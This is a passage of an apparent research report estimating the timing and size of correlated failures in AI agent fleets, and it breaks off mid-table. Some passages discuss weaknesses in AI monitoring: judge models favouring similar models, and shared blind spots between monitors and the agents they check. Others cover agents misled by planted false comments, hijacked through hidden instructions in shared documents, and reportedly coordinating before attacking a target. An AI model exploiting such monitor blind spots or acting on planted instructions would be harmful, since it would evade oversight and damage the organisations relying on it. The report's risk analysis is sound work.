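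Simple agreement rates can mislead because good models agree whenever they are both right. Two independent models with 90% accuracy agree on at least 81% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a score of

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. They measured similarity with a score that is zero for models that agree no more than independent ones would. The score also accounts for how likely the models are to give each wrong answer.

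In the same study, nine models judged other models' answers and gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. A company that uses one model to monitor agents running on another may therefore miss some of the mistakes both models make.

More capable models should make fewer mistakes overall, which would counteract a rise in beta. The rate of shared failures is the total failure rate multiplied by beta. If a new generation of models halves the total failure rate but doubles beta, shared failures stay as common as before, even though each agent is more reliable.

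### Model agents in a simulated market

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) used simulated trading to study what happens when many agents act on the same information, which tests of single answers don't show. They first gave seven models 64 market scenarios and asked each one how much it would buy or sell. They subtracted from each response the part explained by the gap between the asset's price and its true value, then compared what was left across all 21 pairs of models.

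Pairs of more capable models were more alike in their leftover behaviour, while sharing a provider made no significant difference. Averaging over several models reduced the variance of this behaviour from 0.021 for one model, but could not bring it below 0.010 however many models were included. The 21 pairs are weaker evidence than 21 independent pairs would be, because each of the seven models appears in six of them.

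Next, Ross and colleagues simulated whole markets in which copies of one model traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. When the model agents had accurate information, adding more of them kept the price closer to the true value. The researchers then gave every agent eight false comments saying that the official estimate of the asset's value was 25% to 30% too high. In markets made up only of model agents, the pricing error rose to five to seven times that of a market with only random traders.

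This experiment resembles a large wrong action more closely than any multiple-choice test does, because every agent received the same false information in the same round and their orders moved a shared price. But the comments also told agents to trade on the lower value, so some of the effect may come from agents following bad instructions. Each market contained only one model, so the experiment does not show whether a mix of models would have been safer.

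### Why shared mistakes in tests may not mean simultaneous failures at work

A test gives every model the same question, whereas agents at work do different tasks at different times. Suppose 10,000 agents share a flaw that one task in 10,000 triggers, and each agent does ten tasks a day. The flaw causes about ten failures a day, scattered across many companies, and from the outside they look independent. The agents fail together only if the trigger reaches them all at once, for example because a popular tool changes the format of its output. For wrong actions, beta therefore depends at least as much on shared triggers as on shared flaws.

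Kim and colleagues' agreement rates also don't measure how often two models are wrong on the same task. If both are wrong on 2% of tasks and agree on 60% of those, they make the same mistake on only 1.2% of tasks. Multiple-choice questions may also exaggerate agreement because they offer few wrong answers, one of which is often tempting. An agent that writes an email or edits a program can go wrong in many more ways.

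None of these tests covers stoppages. Whether two models misunderstand the same question has little to do with whether their servers fail at the same time.

Not every test finds strong dependence. Tunctürk and colleagues had three models read official hazard statements for nine chemicals, ten times each. If the models failed independently, two of them would be expected to fail together in about three runs, but this never happened. The researchers consider this weak evidence because each model's failures were concentrated in a few chemicals.

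Some tasks resemble a test because many systems receive the same input. Job applicants, for instance, send one résumé to many employers. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms' interview decisions had been independent.

Tests can also understate the danger because they usually keep models apart. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that agents working together may reinforce one another's errors instead of checking them. OpenAI's agents communicated before they attacked Hugging Face, which shows that influence between agents is a realistic concern.

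### What ties agents together and what separates them

A fault can reach many agents through anything they share, and each safeguard blocks only some of these routes.

| What agents share | How they could fail together | What would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned | The same input leads to the same mistake | A different model and, to a small extent, random variation |
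| Provider | An outage or a faulty update | A second provider; pinned versions, for updates only |
| Tools and data | A false search result or a changed format reaches all of them | Independent sources |
| Cloud host | Agents on several models lose their servers | A second host |
| Prompts | A bad instruction applies to all of them | Separately written and tested instructions |

A customer who pins a model version keeps using it until they choose to switch. Because customers switch at different times, pinning works rather like a staged rollout. It does not protect against outages or server bugs like those that worsened Claude's answers in 2025.

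Random variation gives agents built on the same model only limited protection against failing together. Models choose their words partly at random, so two agents can handle the same task differently. But when Nogueira and colleagues combined five programs from one model by majority vote, they got only 24% of the improvement that independent failures would have given. Combining programs from different models gave 44%, and varying the prompt made hardly any difference.

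Giving agents different permissions does not make a shared mistake less likely, but it limits the damage. If only 5% of a company's agents can make payments, a flaw that causes wrong payments can lose money only through that 5%.

Shared tools and data are the easiest connections between agents to overlook. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) argues that agents on different models can still have a single point of failure if they rely on the same search index, monitoring data or tools. If three models all read the same false document, their answers are not independent.

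### Do several providers remove the risk?

Trout and colleagues estimate that three model providers account for more than 80% of deployments. If so, the largest accounts for more than a quarter, and a fault that disabled its service would stop all of those deployments except any with a working backup. They consider losses from failures at model providers uninsurable for now, so they advise insurers to exclude them.

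One company can still protect itself against many stoppages by switching to a second provider. Anthropic's reported availability of 99.05% means about 83 hours of downtime a year, and OpenAI's 99.64% for ChatGPT means about 32 hours. If their outages were independent, both would be down together for

0.0095 × 0.0036 × 8,760 = 0.3 hours a year.

This figure is very sensitive to shared causes. If 1% of OpenAI's downtime came from a cause that also stopped Anthropic, the joint downtime would double to about 0.6 hours. At 10%, it would be about 3.4 hours. Even so, a customer who could switch instantly would avoid 96% of Anthropic's downtime, so a second provider is well worth having.

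The calculation assumes that the second provider can take the extra work. If three equal providers served the whole market and one failed, each of the others would need 50% more capacity to replace it, which they may not have. The backup also has to work with the company's prompts and tools, which engineers may have tested on only one model. The backup may also be down at the same time, as happened with ChatGPT, Claude and Grok on 3 September 2026.

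Some companies may prefer to permanently split their agents among several providers. With three equally reliable providers, a company would have shared failures three times as often, but each would stop only a third of its agents. The average loss would be about the same, and a total stoppage would be much rarer. For the market as a whole, more providers would probably bring the first shared failure sooner but make it smaller.

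Switching is less useful against wrong actions, because somebody has to notice them first. Companies could instead ask several models and follow the majority, but studies disagree about how much this helps:

- **Coding agents:** Ron and colleagues found that single programs failed 387 times on average and groups of three failed 131 times. The worst program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times. Voting therefore removed most failures peculiar to one program, but not the bugs that two members shared.
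- **Legal questions:** In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model knew the answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the majority often outvoted it.
- **Chemical hazards:** Voting corrected 36 of the 37 failures by single models that Tunctürk and colleagues recorded. The remaining one got through because a server error had removed one of the three models from the vote. Even so, the best model made no mistakes on its own, so voting did not improve on it.

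Voting seems to help most when nobody knows which model is best. It also multiplies the cost of every task, so companies are more likely to use it for large payments than for routine work.

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that regulators need to limit dependence on any single model before a failure, because monitoring cannot remove the shared risk afterwards. More variety among providers would reduce the number of agents that one outage could stop. It would do less to prevent shared mistakes if the results of Kim and Ross hold for real work, because strong models from different companies also resemble one another. Companies have little reason to create that variety themselves because, as Ross and colleagues point out, each one benefits from choosing the most capable model available, even if everyone would be safer with a wider mix.

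## Estimating when the first large agent failure will come

The first multi-organisation event has almost certainly happened. Anthropic's outage of 3 September 2026 is the clearest case, and its misrouted requests a year earlier probably qualify too. The first billion-dollar event apparently has not happened yet. There are three ways to estimate its date: scale up a failure rate as agents spread, work from the time that has passed without such a failure, or look at how long earlier technologies took to have a comparable one. These give a probability of about 13% to 73% that it will happen in the two years to December 2028.

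### The next multi-organisation event

For this threshold, agents' own record is a better guide than that of older software. Anthropic's reported availability in early 2026 works out at about 20 hours of disruption in 90 days. If a typical outage lasted three hours, that would be about 27 outages a year. If only one in five of them disrupted agents at 100 organisations for at least an hour, there would still be more than five such events a year, and the chance of a year without one would be under 1%.

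Growth in the number of agents should hardly change this rate, which depends mainly on how often the providers' systems break. The big model providers already have far more than 100 business customers, so one more customer does not turn a small outage into a multi-organisation event. Growth matters more for the billion-dollar threshold, because each new customer adds to the loss when a provider's systems break.

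### A failure rate that grows with exposure

A simple model lets the yearly failure rate rise with exposure:

λ(*t*) = λ₀ × *E*(*t*)^γ.

Here λ₀ is today's failure rate, *E*(*t*) is exposure after *t* years as a multiple of today's, and γ (gamma) sets how strongly the failure rate depends on exposure. If γ is 0, the rate never changes. If γ is 1, doubling exposure doubles the rate. If γ is 0.5, exposure has to quadruple before the rate doubles.

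For exposure, one candidate is the computing capacity available to run agents. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimated its growth for the research group Epoch AI from chip sales and the chips' performance. If exposure keeps growing by a factor *g* each year, the expected number of failures in the next *T* years is

λ₀ × (*g*^(γ*T*) − 1) / (γ × ln *g*).

Take a λ₀ of 0.1 a year, which is only an illustration. With *g* at 4.6 and γ at 0.5, the expected number over two years is

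0.1 × (4.6 − 1) / (0.5 × 1.526) = 0.47,

and the chance of at least one failure is 1 − e^(−0.47) = 38%. It would be 18% with γ at 0 and 73% with γ at 1. The same three values put the date by which a failure becomes more likely than not at late 2033 (γ = 0), spring 2029 (γ = 0.5) and mid-2028 (γ = 1).

### Which measure of exposure to use

AI capacity and AI use are growing at very different speeds, and estimates of capacity growth also vary with what is measured. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that ordinary compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year that capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year. Use, measured by the number of tokens (small chunks of text that models read and write) that AI companies process, has been growing about tenfold.

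| Measure of exposure | Yearly growth | Two-year chance, γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute capacity | 2.6× | 18% | 28% | 45% |
| Capacity to run a model of fixed size | 3.4× | 18% | 32% | 58% |
| Capacity to run agents | 4.6× | 18% | 38% | 73% |
| Tokens processed | 10× | 18% | 54% | 99% |

Token counts probably exaggerate exposure. Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, compared with 1.4 trillion for humans. But agents were mostly rereading text. An agent that reads the same file forty times uses far more tokens than one that reads it once, but it puts no more of its owner's business at risk.

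Short-term trends can be even more misleading. Epoch AI found that coding-agent use by OpenAI's own researchers had recently been doubling about every month. A year of growth at that rate would be a 4,096-fold increase, which is not a reasonable forecast.

Capacity is useful because it limits how many agents can run. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, calculated that the chips the world can produce from 2025 through 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents at once on today's best models, or about 1.9 billion on a cheaper one. They based this on shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the part in shortest supply, and warned that slow data centre construction could delay the chips' use. They also doubted whether demand would support so many agents. If it doesn't, exposure will grow more slowly than capacity.

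### Why failures may grow more slowly than agents

Most past failures of shared software began with a change, such as an update, a new configuration file or an altered database permission. A company that starts another agent on a model it already uses increases exposure without making such a change, and a provider with ten million agents on its model does not necessarily make more changes than one with a million. This is the main reason to expect γ to be well below 1.

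γ is unlikely to be zero, because heavier use can cause failures by itself, as it did when it overloaded Waymo's remote staff. Growth also brings new products, data centres and combinations of tools, each of which can fail.

The only direct data on how AI failures grow with use come from Trout and colleagues. They built one index of incidents and another of usage, both set to 1 in 2023. The incident index averages reports in a public database, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic about things like harmful content and banned accounts. The usage index combines the number of ChatGPT and Gemini users, daily ChatGPT messages, tokens, and business spending on AI models, with double weight on spending. By 2025 incidents had risen 3.77-fold and usage 19.26-fold, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80%.

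Those figures imply

γ = ln 3.77 / ln 19.26 = 0.45.

With λ₀ at 0.1 and exposure growing 4.6-fold, that gives a 35% chance of a billion-dollar event in two years.

Trout and colleagues checked their result by removing one data source at a time. Removing OpenAI's disclosures lowers γ to 0.32, and removing the incident database raises it to 0.60. Estimates from single pairs of data series vary more. Comparing database incidents with business spending gives a γ of 0.24, while comparing OpenAI's moderation figures with ChatGPT messages gives 0.93, although the second comparison covers only one year.

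Trout and colleagues acknowledge that their data are poor. They have only three annual values and cannot see most failures inside companies, which have good reasons not to disclose them. They also suspect that the public database misses a growing share of incidents, which would make γ look too low. Moderation figures are also unreliable, because a company that looks harder for misuse finds more of it.

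The more serious problem is that the indices count each incident separately. A chatbot that gives one person dangerous advice adds to the total, but such incidents are little help in estimating how often one fault disables a whole fleet. Models could become more reliable in ordinary use while shared faults stayed just as common.

The estimate also depends on the loss threshold. Suppose faults are no more frequent than today but each costs more as companies rely on more agents. Some faults that would have cost $300 million would then cost over $1 billion. If losses follow a power law with exponent α and grow in proportion to exposure, the rate of billion-dollar events grows as *E*^α, so γ equals α. An α of 0.7 would raise the two-year chance to 50%. Losses will probably grow more slowly than the number of agents, because companies tend to automate their most valuable tasks first. A γ between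 0.3 and 0.7 therefore seems reasonable for a $1 billion threshold.

### Where the starting rate comes from

The choice of λ₀ matters as much as γ, and the evidence for it is no better. Published estimates put losses above $1 billion for three accidents in the past ten years: the CrowdStrike failure, Microsoft's outage of November 2026 and the halt to American flights the next day. That is 0.3 such accidents a year for all shared software. A λ₀ of 0.1 would be right if agent fleets already carried a third as much risk as all that software.

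A third is probably too high, because hospitals, airlines and banks would still function today if every AI agent stopped, though some departments would be disrupted. If agents carried a tenth as much risk, λ₀ would be 0.03, and the chance of a large failure within two years, with γ at 0.5, would fall from 38% to 13%. With λ₀ at 0.3, it would be 76%.

### What the time without a failure shows

Another approach, Laplace's eighteenth-century rule of succession, needs no starting rate. It estimates the chance that something will happen at the next opportunity from how often it has happened so far. After *S* successes in *n* trials, the chance of success in the next trial is (*S* + 1) / (*n* + 2). The extra terms amount to one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so the estimate for an event that has never happened is low but not zero.

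The rule gives inconsistent answers when nothing marks where one trial ends and the next begins. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, give the example of a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. The chance of another decade without one is 67% if a forecaster treats the past decade as one trial, but 52% if each year is a trial. The earthquake risk is the same in both cases, so the estimate should not depend on the forecaster's choice of unit.

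Sevilla and Erdil solve this by treating time as continuous. After *S* events in *T* years, the chance of none in the next *t* years is

(1 + *t*/*T*)^(−(*S* + 1)).

If no event has happened in *T* years, the chance of at least one in the next *t* years simplifies to *t* / (*T* + *t*). After two years without a billion-dollar event, the chance of one in the next year is 1/3. The rule also gives a 50% chance that the wait will last at least another *T* years.

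The difficulty is deciding when the wait began. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but it was a chatbot, not an agent. Anthropic released an early version of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Someone who thinks agents became common in business only recently might start counting from December 2025.

| Start of the count | Years without a billion-dollar event | Chance in the next year | Chance in the next two years |
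|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022, ChatGPT | 4.0 | 20% | 33% |
| December 2024, for a round two years | 2.0 | 33% | 50% |
| February 2025, Claude Code | 1.8 | 36% | 53% |
| December 2025, business use only | 1.0 | 50% | 67% |

The later a forecaster starts counting, the higher the estimated chance of a failure, and one who started a month ago would get 92% for the next year. That is absurd, since a short record doesn't make disaster likely. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule performs badly when the record is short and there are good reasons to expect a long wait. Both conditions apply to billion-dollar failures, which were rare even in software that the whole economy used.

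The rule works better for the multi-organisation threshold, where there are events to count. Two well-documented cases since the start of 2025, Anthropic's misrouted requests and its outage of 3 September 2026, give a 71% chance of another within a year. This estimate is much lower than the one from Anthropic's availability because it leaves out the outages that nobody described in detail.

### Counting agents instead of years

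Laplace's rule also assumes a steady rate, which is hard to defend when exposure is growing 4.6-fold a year. A forecaster could count agent-hours instead of years. At that growth rate, the next year will contain about 3.6 times as many agent-hours as all previous years together. The rule then gives a 78% chance (3.6 / 4.6) that the first large failure will come in the next year.

The start date hardly matters with this method, because so little of the total exposure lies in the early years. The result depends almost entirely on the growth rate. The chance for the next year is 62% using the 2.6-fold growth of ordinary compute, and 90% using the growth of tokens. The method also assumes that γ is 1, which the evidence on incidents contradicts. With γ at 0.5, the chance would be 53%.

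### Starting from a lower probability

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) addresses a similar problem in forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any mental task as well and as cheaply as a person. Laplace's rule, applied to 64 years of AI research without AGI, gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson considered this too high because the rule starts with a 50% chance of success in the first year, which would have been an unreasonable forecast for AGI in 1956.

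Davidson's alternative keeps the structure of Laplace's rule but lets the forecaster choose four inputs:

- the chance of success in the first trial
- how fast the estimate changes as evidence comes in
- the date when the trials began
- what counts as a trial

The forecaster picks the first-trial chance by looking at similar cases, so Davidson calls the result a semi-informative prior. Using a first-year chance of 1 in 300 lowered the estimate for AGI by 2036 from 20% to 4%.

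In the simplest version, if the first-year chance is 1/*X* and *f* years have passed without the event, the chance of it in the next *t* years is

*t* / (*X* + *f* − 1 + *t*).

Suppose a billion-dollar agent failure had a 1 in 10 chance of happening in the first year of wide use. After two years without one, the chance of one in the next two years would be 2 / 13, or 15%. It would be 25% if the first-year chance were 1 in 5, and 9% if it were 1 in 20. The time-invariant Laplace rule gives 50% for the same period.

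The semi-informative prior is the better choice here because it lets the forecaster use the fact that such losses are rare. Its weakness is that the result depends mostly on the first-year chance, which Davidson also found to be the most influential input when forecasting AGI. A first-year chance of 1 in 10 is no better supported than a λ₀ of 0.1, so the two methods should not count as independent evidence.

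Davidson's results also depended on the definition of a trial. Defining a trial as a percentage increase, such as a doubling, in total researchers' work or computing power raised the estimates two- to fourfold, because Davidson expected both to grow unusually fast in the following years. If agent capacity keeps growing at the same rate, however, every year contains about 2.2 doublings, so counting doublings would give the same forecast as counting years. Counting agent-hours instead gives 78% for a single year. Saying only that an estimate "accounts for growth" therefore omits the most important assumption, which is how a trial is defined.

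### How long earlier technologies took

The remaining method compares how long after wide deployment each technology had its first large failure. Here "large" mostly means that the failure affected many organisations, but for robotaxis it means that one company's fleet stopped.

| Technology | Start | First large failure | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud services | March 2006, Amazon's storage service opens | February 2008, that service goes down for a few hours | 1.9 years |
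| High-speed automated trading | 2007, new rules link American stock exchanges | May 2010, flash crash | About 3 years |
| Robotaxis | October 2020, Waymo opens driverless rides to the public in Phoenix | December 2025, Waymo's San Francisco stoppage | 5.2 years |
| Networked computers | January 1983, the ARPANET research network adopts the internet's protocols | November 1988, Morris worm | 5.8 years |
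| Automatic antivirus updates | About 1997 | April 2005, Trend Micro's faulty virus definitions | About 8 years |
| Digital telephone switching | January 1976, AT&T's first digital long-distance switch | January 1990, AT&T's nine-hour failure | 14 years |

The median delay is 5.5 years. The longest is seven times the shortest, and several of the dates are debatable. AT&T's delay would be one month if the count began with the faulty software instead of the first digital switch. If computer-guided selling is to blame for the crash of October 1987, the first trading failure came before the flash crash. American funds had adopted that kind of selling earlier in the 1980s.

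The Morris worm shows that even identifying the first large failure can be hard. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released the program on 2 November 1988. It copied itself between Unix computers by guessing passwords and exploiting flaws in common network programs, including one that handled email. The worm usually checked whether another copy was already running on a machine before settling there. One copy in seven stayed regardless, in case an administrator had faked the answer to keep the worm out. That rate was so high that machines collected dozens of copies and slowed to a halt.

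A common estimate, which began as a rough guess, is that the worm reached 6,000 computers, or about a tenth of the internet. Morris released it deliberately, so it belongs with the attacks, but his own miscalculation caused most of the disruption. The network had collapsed before, on 27 October 1980, when a few corrupted status messages spread from node to node and stopped the whole ARPANET for several hours. The network carried its first message in 1969, 11 years before that failure and 19 years before the worm.

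### Leaving out one technology at a time

One way to test the method is to remove each technology in turn and predict its delay from the median of the other five.

| Technology removed | Predicted delay | Actual delay | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud services | 5.8 years | 1.9 years | 3.9 years too long |
| Automated trading | 5.8 years | 3 years | 2.8 years too long |
| Robotaxis | 5.8 years | 5.2 years | 0.6 years too long |
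| Networked computers | 5.2 years | 5.8 years | 0.6 years too short |
| Antivirus updates | 5.2 years | 8 years | 2.8 years too short |
| Telephone switching | 5.2 years | 14 years | 8.8 years too short |

The average error is more than three years, which is large when the median delay is 5.5 years. The test is also easier than a real forecast, because whoever chose the start dates already knew when the failures happened.

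AI agents are a harder test of the method. Counting from Claude Code's release in February 2025, a median delay of 5.5 years would have put the first multi-organisation event in August 2030. Anthropic's misrouted requests in August 2025 were probably such an event, after about half a year, and its outage of September 2026 almost certainly was, after about a year and a half. Either delay is shorter than for any of the six technologies. If all seven delays came from the same distribution, the newest had a one in seven chance of being the shortest, so this wrong prediction doesn't discredit the method. The obvious explanation for it is that agents run on cloud services that already had millions of customers and a long record of outages, so agents had access to those customers and were exposed to such outages from the start.

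Slower growth in the past may also explain part of the difference. The internet grew from about 560 machines in August 1983 to 56,000 in October 1988, a hundredfold increase, or 6.6 doublings, in just over five years. Agent capacity doubles 2.2 times a year, so it would grow a hundredfold in three years.

### Billion-dollar failures took much longer

Only three of the six technologies have had a failure with a published loss estimate above $1 billion. For networked computers, the ILOVEYOU email worm of May 2000 came 17 years after the start date. The Microsoft outage came almost 21 years after Amazon opened its first cloud service, and the CrowdStrike failure came about 27 years after automatic security updates became common.

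Digital telephone switches, automated trading and robotaxis have had no known billion-dollar failure. Leaving them out would make the typical delay look too short, because their first such failures, if they ever happen, are still in the future. With a standard statistical correction for these unfinished waits, the median delay is about 27 years, which would be the early 2050s if counted from February 2025.

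None of the six technologies had a billion-dollar failure in its first four years. Each technology is a natural trial, so Laplace's original rule applies without an arbitrary choice of unit. With no such failures in six trials, the rule gives a 1/8 (13%) chance that agents will have a billion-dollar failure in their first four years, roughly by the end of 2028.

This estimate is probably too low. In 1987 the internet connected a few tens of thousands of machines, mostly at universities and laboratories, so a failure could hardly have caused a $1 billion loss. Agents reached banks, software companies and airlines within two years. Prices have also risen since the 1980s, so a $1 billion loss is a smaller event now.

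### Comparing reference classes

Someone who expects the first large agent failure to be an accident will look at different past events from someone who expects an attack. Sevilla and Erdil's rule can put these rival reference classes on the same scale. When a record is chosen to start with an event, they leave that event out of the count, because the record is certain to contain it. The record of trading crashes starts with the 1987 crash, so the count for trading crashes excludes it.

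| Reference class | Record | Chance of another such event within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental software failures above $1 billion | 3 in ten years | 52% |
| Cyberattacks above $1 billion | 4 in ten years | 60% |
| Market-wide trading crashes | October 1987 and May 2010 | 9% |
| AI malfunctions above $1 billion | None known since November 2022 | 33% |

The figures in the first three rows cover all failures in each class, and only a fraction of those would begin in an agent fleet. The accident figure also depends heavily on two failures on consecutive days in November 2026, and it falls to 42% if they are counted as a single burst.

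Accidental software failures are the best comparison for agent stoppages because the causes are much the same. Agents depend on updates, configuration files and cloud databases like any other program. These past failures are a poor comparison for wrong actions by agents, because most ordinary software does nothing when it fails.

Trading crashes are a better guide to agents taking wrong actions. In the flash crash, many programs kept running, reacted to the same falling prices, and pushed prices down further. But there have been few such crashes, and their losses are hard to compare with those of other failures. When a program sells shares far too cheaply, the buyer gains what the seller loses. Exchanges can also cancel the worst trades, whereas the deletion of a database can't be canceled.

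Attacks would matter most if someone found a way to take over many agents at once, for example by hiding instructions in a document they all read. Past attack rates are a weak guide because attackers' abilities are changing quickly. More capable AI could make such attacks more common, but Epoch AI's polls of American adults in June and September 2026 found no detectable increase in the share who had experienced a cyber incident.

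AI incidents involve the relevant technology, but most are single mistakes, harmful answers or legal disputes. The class is therefore more useful for estimating γ than for estimating how often fleets fail.

Accidental failures make sense as the main class, with an allowance added for attacks. Averaging all four rows would give trading crashes as much weight as accidents, even though most agents do not trade.

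### Expert opinion and prediction markets

Expert forecasts could add information missing from these records, such as how often providers have narrowly avoided a serious failure. But experts would need a question with a precise threshold and date, because general opinions about risk are hard to convert into a probability and conflict with one another. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one in five businesses reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

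A prediction market would also be hard to settle. Loss estimates for a single outage can differ many times over, so if an agent failure cost about $1 billion, traders would be betting partly on which consultancy published the first estimate. A market on the multi-organisation threshold would be easier to settle, but its answer is already close to certain.

### Comparing the estimates

| Method | Main assumption | Chance of a billion-dollar event by December 2028 | More likely than not by |
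|---|---|---|---|
| Rate scaled to exposure | λ₀ = 0.03, γ = 0.5 | 13% | Late 2030 |
| Rate scaled to exposure | λ₀ = 0.1, γ = 0 | 18% | Late 2033 |
| Rate scaled to exposure | λ₀ = 0.1, γ = 0.5 | 38% | Spring 2029 |
| Rate scaled to exposure | λ₀ = 0.1, γ = 1 | 73% | Mid-2028 |
| Time-invariant Laplace rule | Count starts in November 2022 | 33% | Late 2030 |
| Time-invariant Laplace rule | Count starts in December 2024 | 50% | December 2028 |
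| Semi-informative prior | First-year chance of 1 in 10 | 15% | Late 2037 |
| Earlier technologies | Agents resemble the other six | 13% | Early 2050s |

The highest estimates are the easiest to doubt. A γ of 1 assumes that failures grow in proportion to the number of agents, which AI incidents have not done, and Laplace's rule does not account for the rarity of billion-dollar losses. The estimate from earlier technologies is too low because those technologies spread more slowly than agents. A chance of about 25% by December 2028 is a fair compromise, though anything from 10% to 50% is defensible. The chance that a large failure has occurred would then pass 50% in the early 2030s. These figures depend on a judgment about how much weight to give each estimate in the table.

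The estimate should change quickly if smaller losses appear. With an α of 0.7, about five failures should exceed $100 million for every one that exceeds $1 billion. A λ₀ of 0.1 therefore implies a $100 million fleet failure about every two years at today's exposure, and more often as exposure grows. If two or three happened during 2027, a λ₀ of 0.1 would look too low. A year without any would be only weak evidence of safety, partly because companies rarely publish what an outage cost them.

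## Estimating how large it will be

If the agents running on one large model provider stopped for half a day, the organisations using them would probably lose a few hundred million dollars. The loss could plausibly range from about $20 million to $6 billion. The range is this wide mainly because nobody knows what an hour without agents costs a typical organisation. Agents taking wrong actions could cost more than agents stopping, because the losses keep growing until somebody notices.

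The direct loss from a fleet failure has two parts:

loss = organisations affected × loss per organisation-hour × hours + cost of undoing wrong actions.

Stoppages mostly add to the first part and wrong actions to the second, but many failures add to both. A company whose agents make bad payments has to switch them off, and so also loses their useful work. A stoppage can also do lasting damage. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) points out that generative AI can irreversibly lose its progress on a long task when the service fails partway through.

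### A stoppage at a model provider

The best starting values come from the AWS outage of October 2025. CyberCube estimated that it affected more than 70,000 organisations (Actuarial Review), and Parametrix's *AWS us-east-1 Outage* (2025) puts the loss to US companies at $500 million to $650 million. Dividing the middle of that range by 70,000 organisations and the outage's 14.5 hours gives about $570 per organisation-hour. This is probably a little low, because the 70,000 may include foreign organisations, whose losses are not in the Parametrix figure.

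Suppose that a fault at a model provider stops the agents of 50,000 organisations for 12 hours, and that each organisation loses $600 an hour. The loss is then

50,000 × $600 × 12 = $360 million.

At $30 million an hour, a three-hour outage like Anthropic's in September 2026 would cost $90 million. An outage would have to last about 33 hours to cost $1 billion.

Doubling any of the three inputs doubles the loss, so the loss per organisation-hour matters most because we know least about it. It might be only $100 if most of the agents' tasks can wait. It would be $4,000 if 1% of the organisations were large companies losing $400,000 an hour and the rest lost nothing. A loss of $400,000 an hour is realistic for a severe disruption, because the Fortune 500 companies hit by CrowdStrike's update lost $43.6 million on average, or about $450,000 an hour if the disruption lasted four days.

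The number of organisations could reasonably be between 10,000 and 150,000, and the duration between 3 and 72 hours. If each of the three ranges has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and the inputs are independent and lognormally distributed, the total loss has a 90% chance of falling between $22 million and $5.8 billion, and a 27% chance of exceeding $1 billion. The loss per organisation-hour accounts for 44% of the uncertainty (measured as the variance of the total loss's logarithm), the duration for about a third, and the number of organisations for about a quarter.

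The 27% applies only to a serious stoppage. It also reflects how little is known about costs as much as real differences between failures, so multiplying it by the number of outages per year would be a mistake. No AI outage has had a known loss close to $1 billion, so the top of the range is less likely today than it will be once companies depend more on agents.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Ordinary software has already lost money quickly by taking wrong actions. In late July 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to stock exchanges. A technician missed the eighth, which still contained an old trading function. The new code reused a flag, or switch, that had once activated that function.

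When the market opened on 1 August, the seven updated servers worked properly. On the eighth server, the flag activated the old function, which kept sending orders because it no longer detected when a customer's order had been filled. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight first estimated its loss at $440 million, or nearly $10 million a minute, and later at almost $460 million.

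The SEC's investigation found that Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened. Nobody acted on them, because they were not designed as alerts. Knight then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven working servers, which activated the old function on those too. The firm had no control to stop its orders automatically once its total position became too large. The exchanges cancelled trades in only six of the 154 affected stocks, so Knight had to take a loss selling most of what it had bought.

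At the same rate, Knight would have lost $1 billion in about 100 minutes. A single company can therefore cause a billion-dollar event if it lets its programs spend enough, although few companies besides financial firms let software spend that much.

### The flash crash

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 involved many firms and had no single faulty program. According to a report by the SEC and the futures regulator, the CFTC, an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster.

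In one 14-second period, high-speed firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The futures exchange's systems then paused trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in individual shares that had been made at prices at least 60% away from their earlier level.

Nearly $1 trillion of market value disappeared on paper, but most of it returned within minutes, so the direct loss was far smaller. The same could happen with agents that trade with one another or change prices in response to one another. A headline figure for such a failure could be many times the direct loss, because it would include temporary price changes.

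### Wrong payments at many companies

Now suppose that a model update makes payment agents at 5,000 companies send some money to the wrong accounts. Each company's agents make 200 payments an hour, averaging $500, and 10% of them are wrong. Eight hours pass before anyone stops them:

5,000 × 200 × 10% × 8 = 800,000 wrong payments.

If the companies never recover 30% of the money, they lose $120 million. They also have to check all 8 million payments to find the wrong ones. Each check takes an employee about ten minutes and costs $10, which adds $80 million. The total loss is $200 million.

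The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their central values.

| Failure | Input | Low | Central | High | Total loss, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
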